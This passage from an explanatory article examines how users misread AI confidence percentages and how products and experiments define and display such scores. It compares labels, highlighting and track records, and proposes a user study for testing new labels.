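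The participants' views of their own ability are better evidence of distrust. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may also hesitate to call someone a liar, which would be neither misreading the number nor distrusting it.

Participants may also have misread the AI's score. The deceptive accounts mixed lies into otherwise true stories, so a participant could have taken −30 to show how much of the account was false. The intended meaning was how sure the AI was that the account was deceptive. Using the same slider for both verdicts made the scale familiar but didn't rule out this misreading. The experiment measured how far participants accepted the verdicts, but nobody asked them what they took the AI's confidence to mean.

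After the task, 52 people could not pick the AI's overall accuracy from a list of six options, even though it had been stated plainly. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis.

### How common is each reading?

No published experiment seems to have asked users directly what an AI system's percentage refers to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) observes that earlier studies presented uncertainty as a single score or a simple phrase, which may be one reason this question has received so little attention.

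The interviews by Warren and colleagues come closest. They show that several readings exist, but eight people are far too few to show how common each one is. If one of the eight holds a certain reading, the share among all users could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about half. The interviews may also have missed some readings. If one user in ten holds a reading, there is about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of eight randomly chosen users holds it.

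The interviewees weren't a random sample either, since all were under 30. In Berlin, younger adults understood the Prozac sentence as intended much more often than older ones did. If age matters as much for AI percentages, interviews with young people could make misreadings look rarer than they are.

Patients have similar trouble with other scores. *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* describes interviews about an AI system that estimates the risk that an irregular heartbeat will return after treatment. One patient said there were "a lot of questions about what 12 means". The 12 was a risk score, not the system's confidence in an answer, so the comment is only indirect evidence of how users read confidence.

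The rain surveys suggest how to measure these readings. Researchers could show a large, varied group of users an answer with several claims and a "90% confident" mark, then ask what has to be true for the 90% to be right. They would need an open question as well as a list of options, because the options in the rain surveys partly determined the results. They would also need to ask more than once, because rewording the question changed many people's answers about rain, and several interviewees changed their reading of AI confidence within an hour.

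Such a survey should also ask what people would do next. The umbrella answers showed that a misreading doesn't always change a decision, but it might change one about a drug dose. A user who thinks the chatbot has already checked its claims may take the tablets without looking anything up.

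## How can a display say what its number refers to?

A developer can rule out some of these misreadings by using a more specific label than "90% confident" under the medicine answer. The table compares five possible labels.

| Label | Data the developer needs | Misreading it prevents | Misreading it may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% chance that every claim above is true" | Earlier answers, each graded as entirely true or not | That one of the ten claims is false | That the developer measured the 90% on questions like this one |
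| "Of 200 answers on drug doses that we marked 90%, 132 were right" | Graded answers on drug doses | That the 90% comes from checking this answer | That the record covers unusual questions, such as a child's dose of a new drug |
| The maximum dose in red, with "check this" | A score for each claim, and graded claims | That every claim is equally doubtful | That somebody has checked the other nine |
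| "Often wrong about doses, usually right about side effects" | Graded answers on each topic | That the chatbot is equally reliable on every topic | That the side effects in this answer are right |
| "We have not measured how often answers like this are right" | None | That a measurement supports the answer | That the answer is probably wrong |

Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents or how the system arrived at it. One of their interviewees wanted the chatbot to put doubtful parts in bold and ask users to fact-check them. A developer can also combine labels, for example by coloring the maximum dose and showing the system's track record on doses beside it.

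### What existing products mean by a percentage

Companies that sell software with confidence scores often define those scores in their documentation, and the definitions differ even between products that do the same job.

Software that reads scanned invoices and forms scores each value it extracts. According to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a score of 0.95 for a field, such as the total on an invoice, means that the value is likely to be right 19 times out of 20. Ragsdale, in *Introducing Confidence Scores*, describes a similar product from LandingAI, where a score of 0.80 means only that the software was less certain than at 0.95, not that the value has an 80% chance of being right. Ragsdale suggests sending anything at or below 0.95 to a human reviewer. A customer who switched from Microsoft's product to LandingAI's could keep the same cutoff without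 noticing that the score no longer corresponds to an error rate.

Microsoft gives separate scores for cells, rows and whole tables, which makes it clear what each score refers to. A correct cell in a row with other mistakes should get a high cell score and a low row score. An empty cell also gets a score, which is the confidence that the form has no value there.

The same documentation describes other scores that measure different things. The document type score reflects how closely a document resembles the training documents, which is the familiarity reading from the first section. For models that customers train themselves, the field score reflects whether the software found the right place on the page, and a word score reflects whether it read the characters correctly. The field score has included the word scores since a November 2024 version, so a field score of 0.95 from an earlier version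 may not mean the same as one from a later version.

Programs that detect AI writing differ more visibly in what their percentages mean. On Turnitin, "50% AI" means that half of the sentences it evaluated scored above a threshold, and Pangram also uses 50% to mean half of the document. On GPTZero, the percentage is the program's confidence in its classification of the whole text, so "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. Adam explains in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* that GPTZero added a "mixed" class because users could read 50% as either an even chance that AI wrote the text or a sign that AI wrote half of it. If a student writes the first half of an essay and a chatbot writes the second, Turnitin should show about 50%, while GPTZero should show high confidence in "mixed".

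Turnitin highlights the passages that AI probably wrote, while GPTZero highlights the sentences that most influenced its result.

GPTZero also ties its wording to error rates: below 2% for "highly confident", about 10% for "moderately confident", and 14% or more for "uncertain". This is useful, but an error rate also refers to a particular set of texts. Adam points out that the rate is an average, and that some combinations of length, tone and structure produce more errors than others.

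Turnitin's target of under 1% false positives is a share of all human-written documents, not of flagged documents. Suppose students wrote 900 of 1,000 essays themselves, and the detector flags 9 of those (1%) and 80 of the other 100. Then students wrote about 10% of the flagged essays (9 of 89) themselves.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, scores each amino acid in the chain from 0 to 100. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT* explains that the score estimates how well the predicted shape around that amino acid would agree with an experiment. The score is not a probability. Above 90, the protein's backbone and side chains are usually accurate, while above 70 the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced.

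A protein can have high scores throughout even when its parts are in the wrong positions relative to each other. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* describes a second score for these relative positions. The score is an expected error in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a probability.

Even this careful definition doesn't specify whether the protein is attached to another one. AlphaFold gives high scores to a coiled shape for the human protein 4E-BP2, which in nature has this shape only when attached to another protein. The prediction is therefore right only for the attached protein.

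### Showing the record

The label "Of 200 answers on drug doses that we marked 90%, 132 were right" gives the reference class and the result. It also shows that 90% was too high, since only 66% of the answers were right. The label still needs a definition of "right", such as containing no false claim.

A developer who knows this should change the 90% itself rather than rely on a note. Some users will read only the larger number, and a note has no effect on software that automatically accepts everything marked 90% or more. Warnings can also lead people to reject more correct suggestions, as happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident.

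The corrected label could read "66% likely to be right, based on 200 earlier answers on drug doses". The developer should then test the 66% figure on new answers, because it is bound to match the 200 answers it came from.

A record for a narrower class is less certain. Suppose 18 of 20 answers on children's antibiotic doses were right. That is 90%, but luck could easily have raised or lowered it. The rough formula from the section on groups fails here, because its range would extend to 103%. A better 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, includes every true rate r that satisfies:

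distance between r and the observed share ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

| Record | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

A parent might accept a 3% risk of a wrong dose but not a 30% risk, and 20 answers are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. For the 132 right answers out of 200, the interval is 59% to 72%, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 66% and 90%.

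Dividing answers into many narrow classes also makes some records look too good by chance. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 graded answers into 50 classes of 20, and the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% in every class. By luck alone, about ten of the classes will have 18 or more right answers. Users with questions in those classes will see a record of 90% or better, and nothing on the screen will show that it is higher than the chatbot's true accuracy.

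### Describing strong and weak areas

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a display that resembles a record for a narrow class. They asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and some also saw information about its reliability.

| What participants saw | Right predictions |
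|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| The prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. To find "similar people", the researchers trained a second program to sort cases by where the AI tended to make mistakes. Participants saw a line such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", but weren't told what made those individuals similar.

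The researchers also chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the added figure was below 80% for four of them, a useful warning, and above 80% for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw a confidence score had 39% lower odds of following a mistake when the score was below 80%, but 2.8 times the odds when it was above 80%. For those shown accuracy among similar people instead, the odds were 45% lower when the figure was below 80% and 1.9 times as high when it was above 80%.

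People used both figures, and each misled them when it was too high. Behzad and colleagues think accuracy for similar people was slightly more helpful for deciding when to trust the AI, but the two displays did not differ significantly.

A description in words can also show what kind of mistake to expect. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people learned how an AI performed on certain groups of cases. The descriptions significantly improved people's accuracy when they worked with the AI, partly because they could correct its mistakes in the cases described. For the medicine answer, the description might be "This chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose when the question is about a child." A parent would then know what to look up, which they couldn't learn from a percentage. But the developer has to find the pattern first,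 and users may assume there are no others.

### Marking doubtful passages

Highlighting worked well in an experiment with a search tool built on GPT-3. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used the tool to compare the cargo space and length of two cars. For some, the tool highlighted measurements with a token probability of 50% or less in red. For others, it also highlighted the remaining measurements in green.

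In the last of three comparisons, the tool's first answer was often wrong. Only 26% of the people who saw no colors chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red and 58% of those who saw red and green. Many of those who saw red asked the tool again. This was a favorable test, because the researchers made the doubtful measurements the wrong ones and gave the tool correct measurements for later questions.

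*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a drawback in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and counted the beans in two photos of jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with its less probable words highlighted, and another saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

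| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting significantly increased how often people rejected wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often. On these questions that drop could be due to chance, but on the jars it was significant, with the share of people who fully adopted helpful advice falling from 47% to 30%.

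Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, so caution was more useful than it would be with a reliable chatbot. If the rates in the table held for advice that was right nine times in ten, people would make the right choice 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting.

One reason may be that the highlights marked improbable words rather than doubtful facts. Participants learned that the colors meant "uncertain", but not that the colors came from token probabilities.

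Villavicencio and colleagues found the opposite effect on agreement. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, with chatbot answers that were wrong half the time. People agreed with the chatbot 67% of the time when the display didn't show uncertainty, and 73% of the time when color showed the uncertainty of each word. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Perhaps an answer with only a few dark words looked mostly reliable. Unlike the people in the previous experiment, these participants had not committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's.

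A third group saw a diagram of the answer's argument with a percentage for each step, and checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. But they searched on 34% of the questions where the chatbot was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right, so much of the searching they skipped was unnecessary. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. It was between 62% and 66% in all of them, including one that saw a single score for the whole answer.

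The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how finely the display divided the answer, because the displays also looked different and their percentages came from different sources. The model generated the percentages for whole answers and for steps as text, while those for words came from token probabilities.

Highlighting also affects how people read the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats in every attempt, since these may not be highlighted. A line such as "We have not checked the unmarked claims" could help.

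### Showing no number

A developer without graded answers has no basis for a percentage, although the system can still produce one. A product whose score only ranks passages by certainty could show "check these first" instead of the score.

Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19%, because false positives are a particular concern at low scores. This prevents a teacher from acting on "8% AI", but a teacher who doesn't know the rule can't tell what the asterisk means. A chatbot that left out some scores without explanation would cause the same problem, since users could think either that the answer needs no warning or that something went wrong.

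The reminder in the experiment by Bo and colleagues shows that words without a number can help. On the logic questions, it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62, but it had no such effect on the jars. Participants in that group saw the same reminder with every answer, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it with longer use.

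### Testing a label

The survey proposed in the previous section would show how people read the current mark. To find out whether a new label is better, a developer also has to compare the two and observe what people do:

1. Assign people at random to the old label, the new label or no label, and show them the same medicine answer.
2. Ask what would have to be true for the number to be right, and let them reply in their own words.
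3. Ask again with a list of options. Gigerenzer and Galesic kept the 30–50% in every option and changed only what it referred to, and the same works here: 90% of the claims, 90% of the answers with this mark, 90% of the sources, or something else.
4. Ask how many of 100 answers with this label would contain a false claim, and how likely this answer is to contain one.
5. Give people several more questions, some with wrong answers, and let them open the medicine's leaflet before they decide.

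The open question has to come first, because seeing the options would suggest replies. Graders shouldn't know which label each person saw.

The fourth step tests whether people can use the definition, since someone could pick the right option just by matching its words to the label. If the label reads "90% chance that every claim above is true", about 10 in 100 answers with that label should contain a false claim. Someone who thinks the label means that a tenth of each answer is false would say that all 100 do. Someone who gives the right meaning but expects 40 has understood the label and doesn't believe it.

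In the last step, the developer should record how often people follow right answers, how often they reject wrong ones, and how often they open the leaflet in each case. A label that only makes people more suspicious will make them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The total number of checks is a poor measure too, because the group with the argument diagram searched less but targeted its searches better.

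The test needs a realistic share of right answers, since the same highlighting can help people using an unreliable chatbot and hurt people using a reliable one. It should also include wrong answers with high confidence numbers, like the four in the income experiment, because a label that people trust more can do more harm when it is wrong.

A small test can easily miss a moderate improvement in understanding. If half of users understand the old label, a developer needs nearly 400 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with the new one. Effects on decisions may be smaller, and detecting them would then take more people. A second test after some weeks of use would show whether people still read the label.
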